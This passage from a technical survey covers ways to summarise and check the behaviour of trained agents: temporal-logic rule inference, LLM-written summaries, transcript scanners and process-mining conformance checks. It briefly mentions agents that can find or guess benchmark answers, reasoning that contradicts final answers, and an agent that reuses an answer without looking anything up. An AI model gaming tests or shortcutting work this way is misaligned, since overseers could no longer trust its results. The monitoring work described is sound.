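They then tested the method on people setting a dinner table. Six participants gave 71 demonstrations, placing up to eight pieces (two plates, a bowl, a fork, a knife, a spoon, a glass and a mug) depending on the meal. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true rule was that the wrists stay away from a centrepiece, every required piece ends up in its place, and the large plate, small plate and bowl go down in that order.

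With the prior based on independent chains, the true rule was among the five most probable in all cases. With the prior based on trees, which favours long sequences, the most probable rule after all 71 demonstrations had one extra clause, requiring the fork to go down before the spoon. Shah and colleagues measure similarity as the number of clauses that two rules share, divided by the number that appear in either. The true rule has 12 clauses, counting all three pairs in the plate order, so a rule with one extra clause scores 12/13, or about 92%.

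Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke the extra clause, so it describes what happened quite accurately, but nobody was required to put the fork down first. A rule can therefore have a similarity of 92% and still contain a mistake that would matter to someone using it to judge new runs. The 67 demonstrations that satisfied the clause also didn't necessarily all place the fork first, because any table setting that needed no fork would satisfy it automatically.

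Failed runs can help in inferring the right rule, but a few may not be enough. Shah and colleagues also used 24 simulated air-combat exercises that an expert had marked as achieving or missing each objective. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The inferred rule included this limit but also required the attack aircraft to release their weapons, which often accompanied success but wasn't part of the objective. On exercises held out from training, the method scored 0.877 out of 1 on this objective, compared with 0.481 for neural networks. The networks were a weak comparison because they tended to predict the most common outcome every time.

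The inference isn't cheap. In the simulated tasks, it took an average of 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50.

### Comparing the demonstrator with random behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) dealt with the trivial formula "true" differently in an early paper on inferring rules from an agent's behaviour, *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They looked for formulas that the demonstrator satisfies better than an agent acting at random. Random behaviour also satisfies "true", so that formula gains nothing by this measure.

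They worked with *Markov decision processes*, models that give the probability of each next state for every state and action. Their *violation cost* is the smallest discounted number of steps one would have to delete to make a run satisfy the formula:

Viol(run) = min_N Σ_{t∈N} γᵗ

where N is a set of steps whose deletion makes the formula true. Suppose the formula is "always good", γ is 0.9, and a run is good at step 0 but bad at steps 1 and 2. Deleting the two bad steps costs 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The method subtracts the expected cost of random behaviour and trades the result off against the length of the formula. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, searches for formulas that no other beats on both counts.

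One test had a good state and a bad state. The demonstrator always tried to reach the good state, but each attempt had a 1% chance of success. When the method used only the states visited, it returned the correct formula, "always good", in 2 of 20 searches. In the other 18 it returned "always false", which is impossible to satisfy but had the same score. When the method also used the demonstrator's choice of actions, it found the correct formula in all 20 searches.

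In the other test, a robot vacuumed a dirty room and recharged its battery. None of the 20 searches found the formula that had produced the behaviour, G((X vacuum) U roomClean), but all of them found "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again". Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these may be better descriptions because they are simpler and lead to the same behaviour.

But the room was never clean in the recordings, which ended with one unit of dirt left. These formulas describe a goal the robot was working towards, not what happened. A reader could mistake "the room is always clean" for a description of the runs, so a summary has to make clear whether each rule describes a goal or recorded behaviour.

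The method also needs a model of the environment to work out what random behaviour would do. Although the cleaning task had only 77 states, the search that considered actions took about nine hours.

### Formulas that separate policies

A reader choosing between agents may care more about how they differ than what each one does. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) infer formulas that are true of desirable policies and false of undesirable ones. Because chance affects any single run, their formulas apply to a whole policy. For example, P>0.9[F coffee] means the agent eventually gets coffee with probability above 0.9.

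The input is a *Markov chain* for each policy, a model that gives the probability of moving from each state to every other when the agent follows that policy. The program, PriTL, works as follows:

1. List LTL formulas in order of size, skipping those that are equivalent to earlier ones.
2. Calculate the probability that each policy satisfies the formula.
3. Take the lowest probability among the good policies and the highest among the bad ones. If the gap is more than 0.05, return the formula with a threshold halfway between them.
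4. If no single formula works, try combinations with "and" and "or".

If every good policy avoids holes with probability at least 0.9 and no bad policy does so with probability above 0.5, the result is P>0.7[G ¬hole].

The researchers tested PriTL on Frozen Lake, an 8 × 8 grid of ice with holes and two camps, a and b. The ice is slippery, so an agent moves in its intended direction only a third of the time. Each test compared ten good policies with ten bad ones. In the table, F G a means that the agent eventually stays at camp a, and G F a means that it is at camp a again and again.

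| Task of the good policies | Task of the bad policies | Formula found | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a, avoid holes | Reach a | P>0.76[G ¬hole] | 1.8 |
| Reach a, avoid holes | Only one of these | P>0.76[¬hole U a] | 3.4 |
| Stay at a, avoid holes | Reach a, avoid holes | P>0.49[F G a] or P>0.49[G F a] | 4.9 |
| Keep returning to a and leaving it, avoid holes | Stay at a, avoid holes | P>0.5[G F ¬a] | 3.9 |
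| Reach a and b, avoid holes | Reach only one camp, avoid holes | P>0.5[F a] and P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 |

These formulas are short and quick to find, but they describe only the difference between the two groups. The first formula doesn't mention the camp, because both groups had learned to reach it. Its threshold of 0.76 is the halfway point between the groups, though it is easy to misread as a policy's chance of avoiding the holes.

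In another test, the good policies were well trained and the bad ones poorly trained on the same task, which was to reach camp a and then camp b. From the larger samples, PriTL inferred that the good policies were likely to reach a and likely to reach b. Roy and colleagues count this as a success because it is more precise than the formula from the smallest sample, which included only b. But it omits the order, so someone who read it as a description of the good policies would not learn that the task was to reach a first.

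A null result from PriTL is also informative, because PriTL searches all the single formulas within its limits. It found no formula separating two versions of a secret-sharing protocol with more than five secrets. This shows that no formula of up to six parts, with temporal operators nested at most two deep, separates the versions by more than 0.05, but it doesn't prove that they behave alike.

The greater restriction is that the Frozen Lake tests took complete models of the policies as input, with 900 to 3,200 states in total. Someone with only recordings would have to estimate the probabilities from them, and a gap of 0.05 could then easily be due to chance.

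### Uncertain recordings

A faulty sensor can make a good run appear to break a rule. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) therefore treats each recording as one of several possible versions of what happened. The user limits how many true-or-false values may be wrong. The method considers every version of the run within that limit and looks for a short formula that fits at least one version of each good run and rejects at least one version of each bad run. It can also ignore a set share of the runs.

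A run of two steps with two propositions has five versions with at most one error. A run of five steps with three propositions has 16 versions with at most one error and 1,941 with up to four. Because the number grows this quickly, the method needs a lot of computation for longer runs.

One test used an air-conditioning system with the true rule "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step":

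G( (hot ∧ occupied) → X AC )

where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The researchers introduced errors into the recordings in four different ways and told the method that its formula had to mention occupancy and the air conditioning. In three cases it returned G(AC → occupied), "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". This reverses the implication and leaves out the temperature. A system that never turned the air conditioning on would satisfy it perfectly while breaking the true rule in every hot, occupied room.

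These four searches took between 6.5 and 73.1 seconds. An older method given the same hint took at most 2.3 seconds and found the same reversed rule in one case.

Fahim and colleagues also tried six common kinds of formula, and report that their method recovered part of the time structure in five. It didn't recover the exact formula in any of the ten tests. Three times it made the same mistake as our first attempt at the file agent's rule, returning an "until" formula that wrongly rejects runs in which the second event never happens. They call their results preliminary, and judged closeness to the true rule by inspection rather than with a numerical measure.

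A person's explanation can supply some of what the recordings leave out. Gupta and colleagues gave a language model, ChatGPT 4, recorded runs and a description in English, then used a solver to repair the model's formulas. This produced better formulas than the language model alone in 12 of 17 case studies. In one of these, a web designer explained that users who log in always stay logged in until they log out or their session expires. The language model's formula, F(login → …), began with "eventually" (F) instead of "always", so it is true if there is any moment when nobody logs in.

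### When people misread a correct formula

Formulas such as G ¬hole are easy to understand once the reader knows the symbols. Formulas usually become less clear as temporal operators are nested, and Roy and colleagues note that people consider those with more than three levels hard to interpret. However, a shorter formula isn't always clearer. For example, the file agent's rule can be shortened to ¬(¬authorise U write), "it is not the case that no authorisation happens until a write", but most readers would probably prefer the longer version.

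*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a multi-year study of how people misunderstand LTL, points out that software checks exactly what a formula requires, even if its author meant something else. *STL* (2023), which tested whether people can use temporal logic to judge a system's behaviour, concludes that such formulas are not inherently interpretable. It also found that experts in formal methods were overconfident about how easy the formulas are to understand. This is a serious problem for behaviour summaries, because many papers on inferring rules assume that logical formulas are readable and don't test this on anyone.

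Even the rule "no write before authorise" is easy to misread. The formula accepts the run (authorise, write, write, write), because one authorisation covers every later write, but an auditor might assume that each write needs its own. Showing a few accepted and rejected runs beside the formula would expose this misunderstanding faster than explaining the operators again.

### What the propositions leave out

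No method can find a rule about something its propositions don't describe. Shah and colleagues assume that someone has already supplied the propositions and a way to tell when each is true. For the dinner table, this meant defining where each piece belonged and how far out of place it could be. A participant who banged the plates down wouldn't break any of their rules by doing so, because none of the propositions concerned force.

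Similarly, the file agent's "authorise" label doesn't record which file the permission was for, so an agent could get permission for one file, edit another and still satisfy the rule. Catching this requires separate propositions for each file, such as "authorise file A" and "write file A".

However, adding propositions increases the number of possible rules. With 24 propositions, there are 552 possible rules of the form "no y before x" alone, and a small set of runs will satisfy many of them by coincidence. An inferred rule therefore needs testing on runs that the program didn't use to find it. It also helps to choose propositions based on what could go wrong in the task, instead of using whatever labels the recording software provides.

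## Writing summaries in words with language models

Unlike a logical rule, which can only mention propositions that someone defined in advance, a language model can describe any pattern it finds in the recordings, provided they are available as text. This includes patterns that nobody thought to look for. The model can also write just as fluently about a pattern that isn't there.

### How SySLLM works

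Admoni and colleagues built a system called SySLLM, which turns recordings of a trained game player into a written summary. They tested it on MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles in which an agent moves around a grid, and on Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. It works as follows:

1. Turn each step into text. One program describes what the agent observes, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left." Another describes the action, such as "move forward". For these games, both programs follow fixed rules.
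2. Record 50 runs (5 in Crafter, where runs are much longer) and store the captions in order, with the reward and the number of the run.
3. Give the captions to a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, with a description of the game and instructions to summarise the policy.
4. If the captions are too long for the model to read at once, split them into chunks, summarise each chunk, and then summarise the summaries.
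5. Generate several candidate summaries, because the model writes a different one each time, and pick one.

To pick one, SySLLM turns each candidate Tᵢ into an embedding φ(Tᵢ), finds the centre of the K embeddings, and measures how far each candidate is from it:

c = (1/K) · Σᵢ φ(Tᵢ)

dᵢ = ‖ φ(Tᵢ) − c ‖

The method then ranks the candidates by distance from the centre and takes the middle one rather than the closest. In an earlier version of the work, *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) generated ten candidates and took the fifth closest. They explain that summaries near the centre tend to make general statements, while those farther away include details of particular situations.

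Either a useful detail or an invented one can make a candidate summary differ from the others, so its distance from them isn't enough to tell which it contains. The candidates also come from the same model and captions, so they can all share a mistake.

### Comparison with experts

Six graduate students who had trained such agents watched a two-minute video of each agent and wrote their own summaries, following the same instructions as the model. The researchers split every summary into single claims and compared the model's claims with the experts', counting 1 for a full match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for no match. *Recall* is the share of an expert's claims that the model's summary also contains. If an expert makes four claims and the summary contains two fully and one partly, recall is 2.5/4, or 0.625. *Precision* is the share of the model's claims that the experts support. To measure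 it, the experts also judged claims that they hadn't made themselves.

| Agent | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource collector | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.929 |
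| Mean | 0.840 | 0.839 |

The paper describes both measures as "consistently above 0.8", but this is true only of the means. Four of the eight agents fall below 0.8 on at least one measure. The experts also differed a lot from one another. For the goal-directed agent, which has to find a key and unlock a door, recall was 0.500 against one expert's summary and 0.917 against another's.

These scores are encouraging, but they don't measure fidelity directly. The experts saw two minutes of play, so their approval shows that a claim is plausible given that sample. The model also knew what each game was about, so it could guess, for example, that an agent good at a game about lava avoids lava. Scoring a summary written from the game's description alone would show how much of the experts' agreement came from the recordings.

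Comparing claims with performance figures doesn't solve this problem. For the Lava Gap agent, the paper pairs the claim "Jumps gap consistently" with a success rate of 100%. But MiniGrid has no jump action, and the agent walks through an opening in the lava. "Jumps" may be the researchers' own shorthand, but the success rate is consistent with both jumping and walking, so it can't show which description is correct.

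### What people preferred and what helped them

Admoni and colleagues also compared the text with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV in a study with 192 participants. Each participant watched two minutes of an agent solving the Unlock puzzle and then rated a text summary and a set of clips. The text got higher ratings on all eight questions, and 75.5% of participants preferred it.

Participants then saw only one kind of summary, text or clips, and had to pick the agent it described from three 20-second videos. They did this for three agents: the goal-directed one, one that could see only nearby squares, and one that acted at random. People did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, and accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips for any agent. For the short-sighted agent, people who had read the text were significantly more confident than those who had watched the clips.

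This doesn't prove the two formats are equally good, because the three agents behaved very differently and a harder test might have shown a difference. People who saw clips also had an easier task, since they compared one video with another, while readers had to imagine how the behaviour described would look on screen. Text did about as well despite this disadvantage, which is a reasonable result.

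But the preference doesn't show that readers understood the agents better. They may have preferred the text because it was quicker to absorb, or because it gave reasons that viewers of clips have to work out for themselves. One participant noticed the agent turning at seemingly random corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." The language model had read only captions of what the agent saw and did, so it had no access to the agent's reasons. People may therefore like a summary for the claims that have the least evidence. A study that only asks which summary people prefer would reward a system for adding more of these claims, so it should also include a task with a right answer.

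### Summaries of summaries

Longer recordings need more compression. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how a language model's play changed over 25 rounds of training in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and often betray each other.

A single run has about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One language model shortened each run to about 10,000 tokens, then condensed 36 of these summaries from the same round into a single summary of 10,000 tokens. This reduced 1.8 million tokens to 10,000. A second model read the round summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses, including that the agent increasingly focused on attacking Germany.

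The researchers also looked for patterns with a *sparse autoencoder*. They fed the transcripts to a separate language model, Gemma 3, and converted its internal state x at each token into a much longer list of numbers:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Training determines W and b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Nearly all entries of z are zero at any one token. Each entry, called a *feature*, tends to respond to one kind of text, such as references to Napoleon. These features come from the language model that processed the transcripts, not from the agent that played the game.

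The researchers started with 262,000 features and picked those whose activity in the agent's own output rose or fell most clearly over training. A language model described these features and grouped related ones into hypotheses. For example, it grouped features for Napoleon, royal titles and empire into the hypothesis that the agent increasingly played the part of an emperor.

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated whether each of 54 hypotheses was helpful and whether it was clear. Three language models then judged which of two 250-token passages came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis. After that, 32 volunteers did the same task with 18 of the hypotheses. In the table, a hypothesis passed the model test if it significantly improved accuracy, and the last column counts the hypotheses that people did better with than without.

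| Source of hypothesis | Rated helpful | Rated clear | Passed with models | Helped people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 | not tested |

The hypotheses that experts rated highest were therefore among the least useful. Only one hypothesis from the written summaries helped people, the one about a focus on Germany. With it, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 48% without a hypothesis. The best hypothesis from the features, that the agent divides the map into "your area" and "my area", raised accuracy to 100%.

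These results partly reflect the test, because some behaviours are harder than others to recognise in 250 tokens. A phrase like "your area" is easy to spot, but it is hard to tell that the agent is proposing peace just before attacking, which one hypothesis from the summaries said it did increasingly often. The researchers also chose one passage in each pair because it showed the behaviour, so a high score means that readers can recognise the behaviour, not that it became more common. The evidence for a trend comes from measuring the features over training, and there is no comparable measurement for the written summaries.

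The human results are also noisy, because each hypothesis received at most about 15 responses on average. Three hypotheses described something that became rarer, such as trouble with the tool for submitting orders. People were right about these only 0%, 20% and 25% of the time, so they may have misread the direction of the change.

Yan and colleagues also added ten hypotheses from the grouped features to an untrained model's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report a p-value of 0.006 with ten games per condition, but their averages and spreads give that p-value only with twenty games per condition. With ten, it would be just above 0.05.

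### Tools for querying many transcripts

Other tools let people ask questions about a whole collection of transcripts, the text records of language-model agents. One of these is Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce. It combines database queries, which give exact answers, with steps in which a language model reads text. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* gives this example:

1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
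2. A language model reads each one separately and writes a sentence or two about the agent's mistakes.
3. A query collects the 100 answers.
4. Another model sorts them into five to ten categories.

Because each transcript gets its own answer, users can still look up an unusual mistake that doesn't fit any category. According to Transluce's *Reading Steps*, they can also have the model read a whole transcript, its last five messages or a few messages around an error. By default, the model doesn't see other data about the run, such as its score.

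*3b1b Talent*, a page on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, describes a Docent investigation into why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of cases and the older one in 29%, and the page attributes the lower score to these time-outs. These figures are much easier to check than a statement that the newer model "often struggles with time". But they don't prove the explanation, which requires that the agent could otherwise have completed about a third of the tasks behind the additional time-outs.

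Transluce's guides to these steps give no figures for how accurately the models read. The closest measurements come from Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They used Inspect Scout, a similar tool from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, to build *scanners*, each of which uses a language model to look for one thing in a transcript. The scanners looked for signs of four flaws in tests of agents, and people graded a sample of the transcripts.

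Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, specificity and F1, in that order. *Sensitivity* is the share of flawed transcripts that the scanner flagged, and *specificity* is the share of unflawed transcripts that it did not flag. *F1*, which has a maximum of 1, combines sensitivity with the share of flags that were correct.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can find the answer | 0.70 / 0.84 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.95 / 0.50 |
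| The answer format is unclear | 0.25 / 0.97 / 0.30 | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.37 |
| The agent can guess the answer | 0.93 / 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.94 / 0.54 |
| A tool is broken | 0.74 / 0.89 / 0.27 | 0.17 / 0.92 / 0.14 |

When a flaw is rare, most flags can be false alarms even if specificity is fairly high. GPT-5.4 found 74% of the broken tools, but its F1 of 0.27 implies that only about one flag in six was correct. Some false alarms came from missing context. One test, for example, deliberately leaves software uninstalled because installing it is part of the task, and the scanners reported this as a fault. The human graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often.

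Mohl and colleagues looked for faults in tests rather than habits of agents, so these figures don't carry over directly to behaviour summaries. They do show that accuracy depends heavily on the question and the model. A well-formatted answer isn't necessarily accurate. In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), a reader model reliably returned answers in the required format but missed many of the subtler contradictions between an agent's reasoning and its final answer.

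### Where the errors come from

Errors can begin with the captions, which may leave out something important, such as a jug in a kitchen. Captions also describe what is visible whether or not the policy uses it, which can lead the language model to misdescribe the agent's behaviour. All the experts rejected SySLLM's claim that the Crossing agent "frequently checks for walls in its path". The model may have inferred this from captions that mentioned walls.

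Transcripts of language-model agents can have similar gaps, even though they don't need captions. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that labels the helpers an agent delegates work to, based on the instructions the agent gave them. They warn that a helper may have done something other than what it was told to do.

Splitting the text into chunks can remove rare events from the final summary. Suppose the kitchen arm drops the cup in 5 of 1,000 runs, and the model summarises the runs in 20 chunks of 50. A drop is at most a minor detail in nearly every chunk, so each chunk's summary may reasonably omit it. Even if one summary mentions it, the final summary may omit it because the other 19 don't mention it.

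Summarising in chunks also loses connections and quantities. If the file agent gets permission in one chunk and writes in the next, a model given only the second could report an unauthorised write. And if all twenty summaries state that the arm "sometimes" goes behind the jug, the final model has no way to determine whether that means 20 runs or 400. Asking for counts and run numbers in each chunk's summary would preserve this information.

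The language model can also attribute motives to an agent that has none. One Crafter agent chose its actions at random, yet SySLLM's summary described a "poor survival strategy" and attributed the agent's failed crafting partly to a lack of understanding. Both phrases imply that the agent was trying to survive or to craft something. The failures were real, and the experts gave this summary the highest precision of all, 0.929. But a developer who believed the explanation might try to improve a strategy that didn't exist.

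Words such as "consistently" and "frequently" can hide how little evidence there is. SySLLM's summary of the other Crafter agent reports low variation between episodes, but it is based on only five recorded runs. The claim that the goal-directed Unlock agent takes 15 to 25 steps on average is better because readers can check it against the measured average of 20.25.

### Linking claims to runs

Making the model cite the recordings partly guards against invented or misread events. The example outputs in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) refer to messages by number, and one describes an agent that refused at message 3 but continued at message 7. Yan and colleagues asked for exact quotes and run numbers in their prompts. Docent can attach citations to passages, which readers can follow to check quickly whether an event happened and whether the model read it correctly.

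Citations can get lost when a model summarises summaries. Transluce's *Docent Agent* warns that each step can cite only what it receives directly. If the final step reads only summaries, it can cite only those summaries, and the reader has to trace them back to the original transcripts.

Citations are also little help with claims that something didn't happen. Pilditch and colleagues used Transect on a long run in which an agent attempted a machine-learning research project. A language model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, and gave the same label every time for 81.7% of them. Only two outputs ended up labelled "Hypothesising". Links make it easy to check those two, but not to find hypotheses that the model missed among the other 578. Each output could have only one main label, so a passing idea in a message about debugging might not count. Pilditch and colleagues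 therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour didn't occur, and note that repeated agreement doesn't make a label correct.

A claim about what usually happens needs a count over all the runs and links to the exceptions. Without these, a summary could say "The arm passes in front of the jug" and accurately cite runs 1 to 4 of the kitchen arm, but omit run 5.

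## Checking a summary against fresh runs

Comparing a summary with newly recorded runs tests whether it holds beyond the runs used to build it. When the summary is a sequence or diagram of steps, the tools for this come from *process mining*, which studies how organisations work from the logs their software keeps. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes *conformance checking* as comparing recorded cases, such as the handling of one customer's order, with a model of how the process should go. For a learned agent, the summary takes the place of the model and each new run is a case.

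### Aligning a run to a model

Suppose the summary of a coding agent is that it locates the fault, edits the program, tests the change and submits it. In a fresh run, the agent locates the fault, edits twice and submits. An alignment pairs the steps of the run with those of the model in order and leaves a gap where a step has no partner:

| Run | locate | edit | edit | – | submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
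| Model | locate | edit | – | test | submit |

Matched steps are free, and each extra or missing step costs 1. The algorithm looks for the cheapest alignment, which costs 2 here. In the worst case nothing matches, so all four steps of the run are extra, all four steps of the model are missing, and the cost is 8. Fitness compares the two:

fitness = 1 − cost / worst-case cost = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75

The alignment is more useful than the score because it shows that the agent submitted without testing. Either edit could be treated as the extra one without changing the score, but the test is missing in both alignments.

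Edit distance would put this run only 1 step from the model, by substituting a test for the second edit. Conformance checking normally doesn't allow substitutions, which makes sense here because an extra edit is probably harmless and a missing test may not be. The penalties can also reflect this difference. If a missing test has a penalty of 5, the alignment's total penalty is 6 out of a possible 12, and fitness falls to 0.5.

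Alignment also catches agents that stop early. Replay fitness, the score for state machines, is perfect for a run that stops after (locate, edit), since the model permits both steps. An alignment has to reach the end of the model, so it counts the test and the submission as missing. These are 2 mismatches out of a possible 6, so fitness is 0.67.

Many models permit more than one path. In an example from Rehse and colleagues, activity A comes first, then B and C in either order, then D, and finally either E or F. The algorithm compares a run with the closest permitted path. For the run (A, C, B, E), that path is (A, C, B, D, E), so the algorithm counts the missing D as a deviation but not the order of B and C. Finding the closest path can take a long time in a large model with many parallel steps.

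Researchers have begun to apply conformance checking to language-model agents. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) examines systems in which several agents pass a payment from one to the next, and scores skipped and redundant handoffs separately. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks tool calls against temporal rules. In one of its examples, an agent gives the same answer as before without looking anything up, a change that someone grading only the answers would miss. AgentLTL also ties each tool call to the specific things it concerns, which should help detect when the file agent gets permission for one file and edits another.

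### Why fitness needs precision beside it

A model that permits any step at any time, which process miners call a *flower model*, fits every run perfectly. The equivalent written summary would be "The agent uses its tools to work on the task", which no fresh run could contradict.

*Precision* measures how much a model permits beyond the behaviour in the recordings. In a test in *Precision and Fitness in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2021), a flower model had a fitness of 1 and a precision of 0.25. One common way to calculate precision goes through the runs step by step and compares two counts:

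precision = Σ (next steps seen) / Σ (next steps permitted)

The numerator is the number of different steps that followed the same history somewhere in the recordings. The denominator is the number of different steps the model permits after that history.

The file agent's state machine, which permitted an unauthorised write that never occurred, shows why this is useful. Every recorded run, whether (authorise, read, write) or (browse, read, stop), passes through the same three points:

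| Point in the run | Next steps seen | Permitted by the state machine | Permitted by a flower model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| After authorise or browse | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After read | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 15 |

The machine's precision is 4/5, or 0.80, and the flower model's is 4/15, or 0.27. Both have perfect fitness.

The list of permitted but unseen steps is worth reading in full. For the file agent it has two entries, a write after (browse, read) and a stop after (authorise, read). Only the write is dangerous, but both lower precision equally, so a person has to decide which one matters.

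Fitness can also hide differences between models. *Automated Event Log Generation from Unstructured Text Using Finetuned LLMs* (2026) tests how well language models can reconstruct process logs from text. In a test on records of road traffic fines, one standard method for building process models gave perfect fitness to the original records for every generated log. The original log gave a precision of 0.40. The generated logs all gave less, because they contained behaviour that wasn't in the records. Cho and colleagues had similar trouble when they ran standard process-mining tools on agent recordings. Many of the resulting models were close to flower models, and precision ranged from 0.00 to 0.80.

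*The Imprecisions of Precision Measures in Process Mining* (Tax, Lu and colleagues, 2017) sets out basic requirements for precision scores, such as that two models permitting the same runs should score the same. None of the measures examined in the paper met all of them. In one example, two drawings of the same flower model, which permits every run, scored 0.33 and 0.52. A stricter model, in which every run had to begin with the same step, scored 0.44, so it was rated less precise than one of the drawings of the flower model.

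A model that simply lists the recorded runs gets a perfect precision score, so perfect precision isn't a sensible target. Measuring fitness on fresh runs reveals the problem, because such a model can't reproduce a run it doesn't list. If the fresh runs include a step that a model permitted but the old recordings lacked, that generalisation was correct.

### Distance from a typical run

A gripper's path has no discrete steps to match, so one can measure how far a new run strays from the typical run by aligning the two with DTW and averaging the gaps between matched positions. This finds runs that follow a very different path, such as run 5 of the kitchen arm, whose path was 14 centimetres from run 3's.

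The average can miss short errors. Suppose the gripper closes 3 centimetres to the side of the cup and stays there for half a second of a 15-second run. At ten steps a second, the error affects 5 steps out of 150 and adds only 0.1 centimetres to the average. The run's largest departure from the band around the typical run is a better measure for this:

departure = max over t of | x(t) − μ(t) | / σ(t)

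Here x is the new run, μ is the typical run, and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded runs at that point. If σ is 0.2 centimetres at the grasp, an error of 3 centimetres is 15 standard deviations.

It would be a mistake to flag every run that leaves the band. If a band contains 77% of positions at each moment, and a run consists of 20 independent moments, only about 0.5% of ordinary runs stay inside throughout. The threshold should come from held-out runs, ones that played no part in computing the typical run or its band. (The runs that did will tend to lie closer to it.)

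For example, one can compute the departure for each of 99 held-out runs and use the fifth largest value as the threshold. If the agent and the conditions are the same, a new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of landing above the threshold. With only 19 held-out runs, using the largest value gives the same 5%, but a single odd run can make the threshold far too high.

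A run above the threshold is unusual but not necessarily bad, since the arm may have swerved to avoid someone's hand. DTW can also give a stalled run the same score as a finished one, so a run below the threshold still needs a separate check of its final state.

### Comparing a policy with its demonstrators

The same tools can show where a trained policy departs from the human demonstrations it learned from. Comparing each of 100 demonstrations with each of 100 policy runs would take 10,000 alignments, so it is easier to align both groups to one reference and count the deviations at each step. For the kitchen arm, the reference could be (open drawer, grasp cup, place cup, close drawer). The counts below are invented.

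| Deviation from the reference | 100 demonstrations | 100 policy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Extra grasp | 4 | 27 |
| Cup not placed | 1 | 6 |
| Drawer not closed | 22 | 24 |

The policy often grasps twice, which the demonstrators rarely did, so a summary of the demonstrations would misdescribe how the policy grasps. The policy leaves the drawer open about as often as the demonstrators did and may have learned this from them. The difference in cups not placed is too small to interpret, because chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight.

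The teachers and the policy can leave the drawer open about equally often but in different situations. The teachers might do so when it is full, and the policy when its camera is blocked. Both should therefore start from the same set of situations, and someone should look at the runs behind each count.

A reference computed only from the demonstrations will make them look better than the policy. A written procedure is fairer, as is a typical run computed from equal numbers of demonstrations and policy runs. If the task allows handling the cup and the drawer in either order, the reference should permit both orders.

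*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) uses a related comparison to train language models. It turns each piece of written reasoning into a small process model, aligns that with a reference trace, and scores the attempt by adding up the penalties for unmatched steps. A behaviour summary instead needs the deviations themselves, counted over whole groups of runs.

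### Turning a claim into a count

A written summary must be made precise before anyone can check it. "The arm usually goes in front of the jug" doesn't specify which runs count, where "in front" ends, or how often is "usually". An evaluator could count only runs in which the jug stands between the cup and the drawer, and accept the claim if the arm passes in front in at least 70% of them. The evaluator must set these criteria before looking at the fresh runs, because otherwise it is too easy to adjust the criteria until the claim holds.

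Roy and colleagues give an example of a precise claim in their paper on probabilistic formulas. An agent in an office with a slippery floor has to fetch coffee and deliver it. "It reliably delivers the coffee" becomes

P≥0.9[ F( coffee ∧ F office ) ]

which means that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent reaches the coffee and then, at that moment or later, the office.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 93 of 100 fresh runs. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 86% to 97%, so the claim is plausible but the runs don't establish it. With 930 successes in 1,000 runs, the interval is about 91% to 94%, which supports the claim.

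Some claims can't be tested by counting. For example, if a summary says "The arm goes in front of the jug because it can see the cup better from there", counting how often the arm goes in front of the jug doesn't show whether the better view is the reason.

### Asking people to predict

Counts can show that a summary is true, but people may still misunderstand it. To test what readers have learned, one can pause a fresh run just before a decision, ask them what the agent will do next, and compare their answers with what it does. Some readers should get no summary, or a summary of a different agent, because people can often guess a sensible agent's next move without help.

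The test situations must be chosen carefully. If the kitchen arm passes in front of the jug 80% of the time, someone who always answers "in front" will score 80% on randomly chosen runs without knowing when the arm goes behind. If the test has equal numbers of both routes, the same person scores 50%. The test should also include situations in which the agent fails, since people are most likely to guess wrong there.

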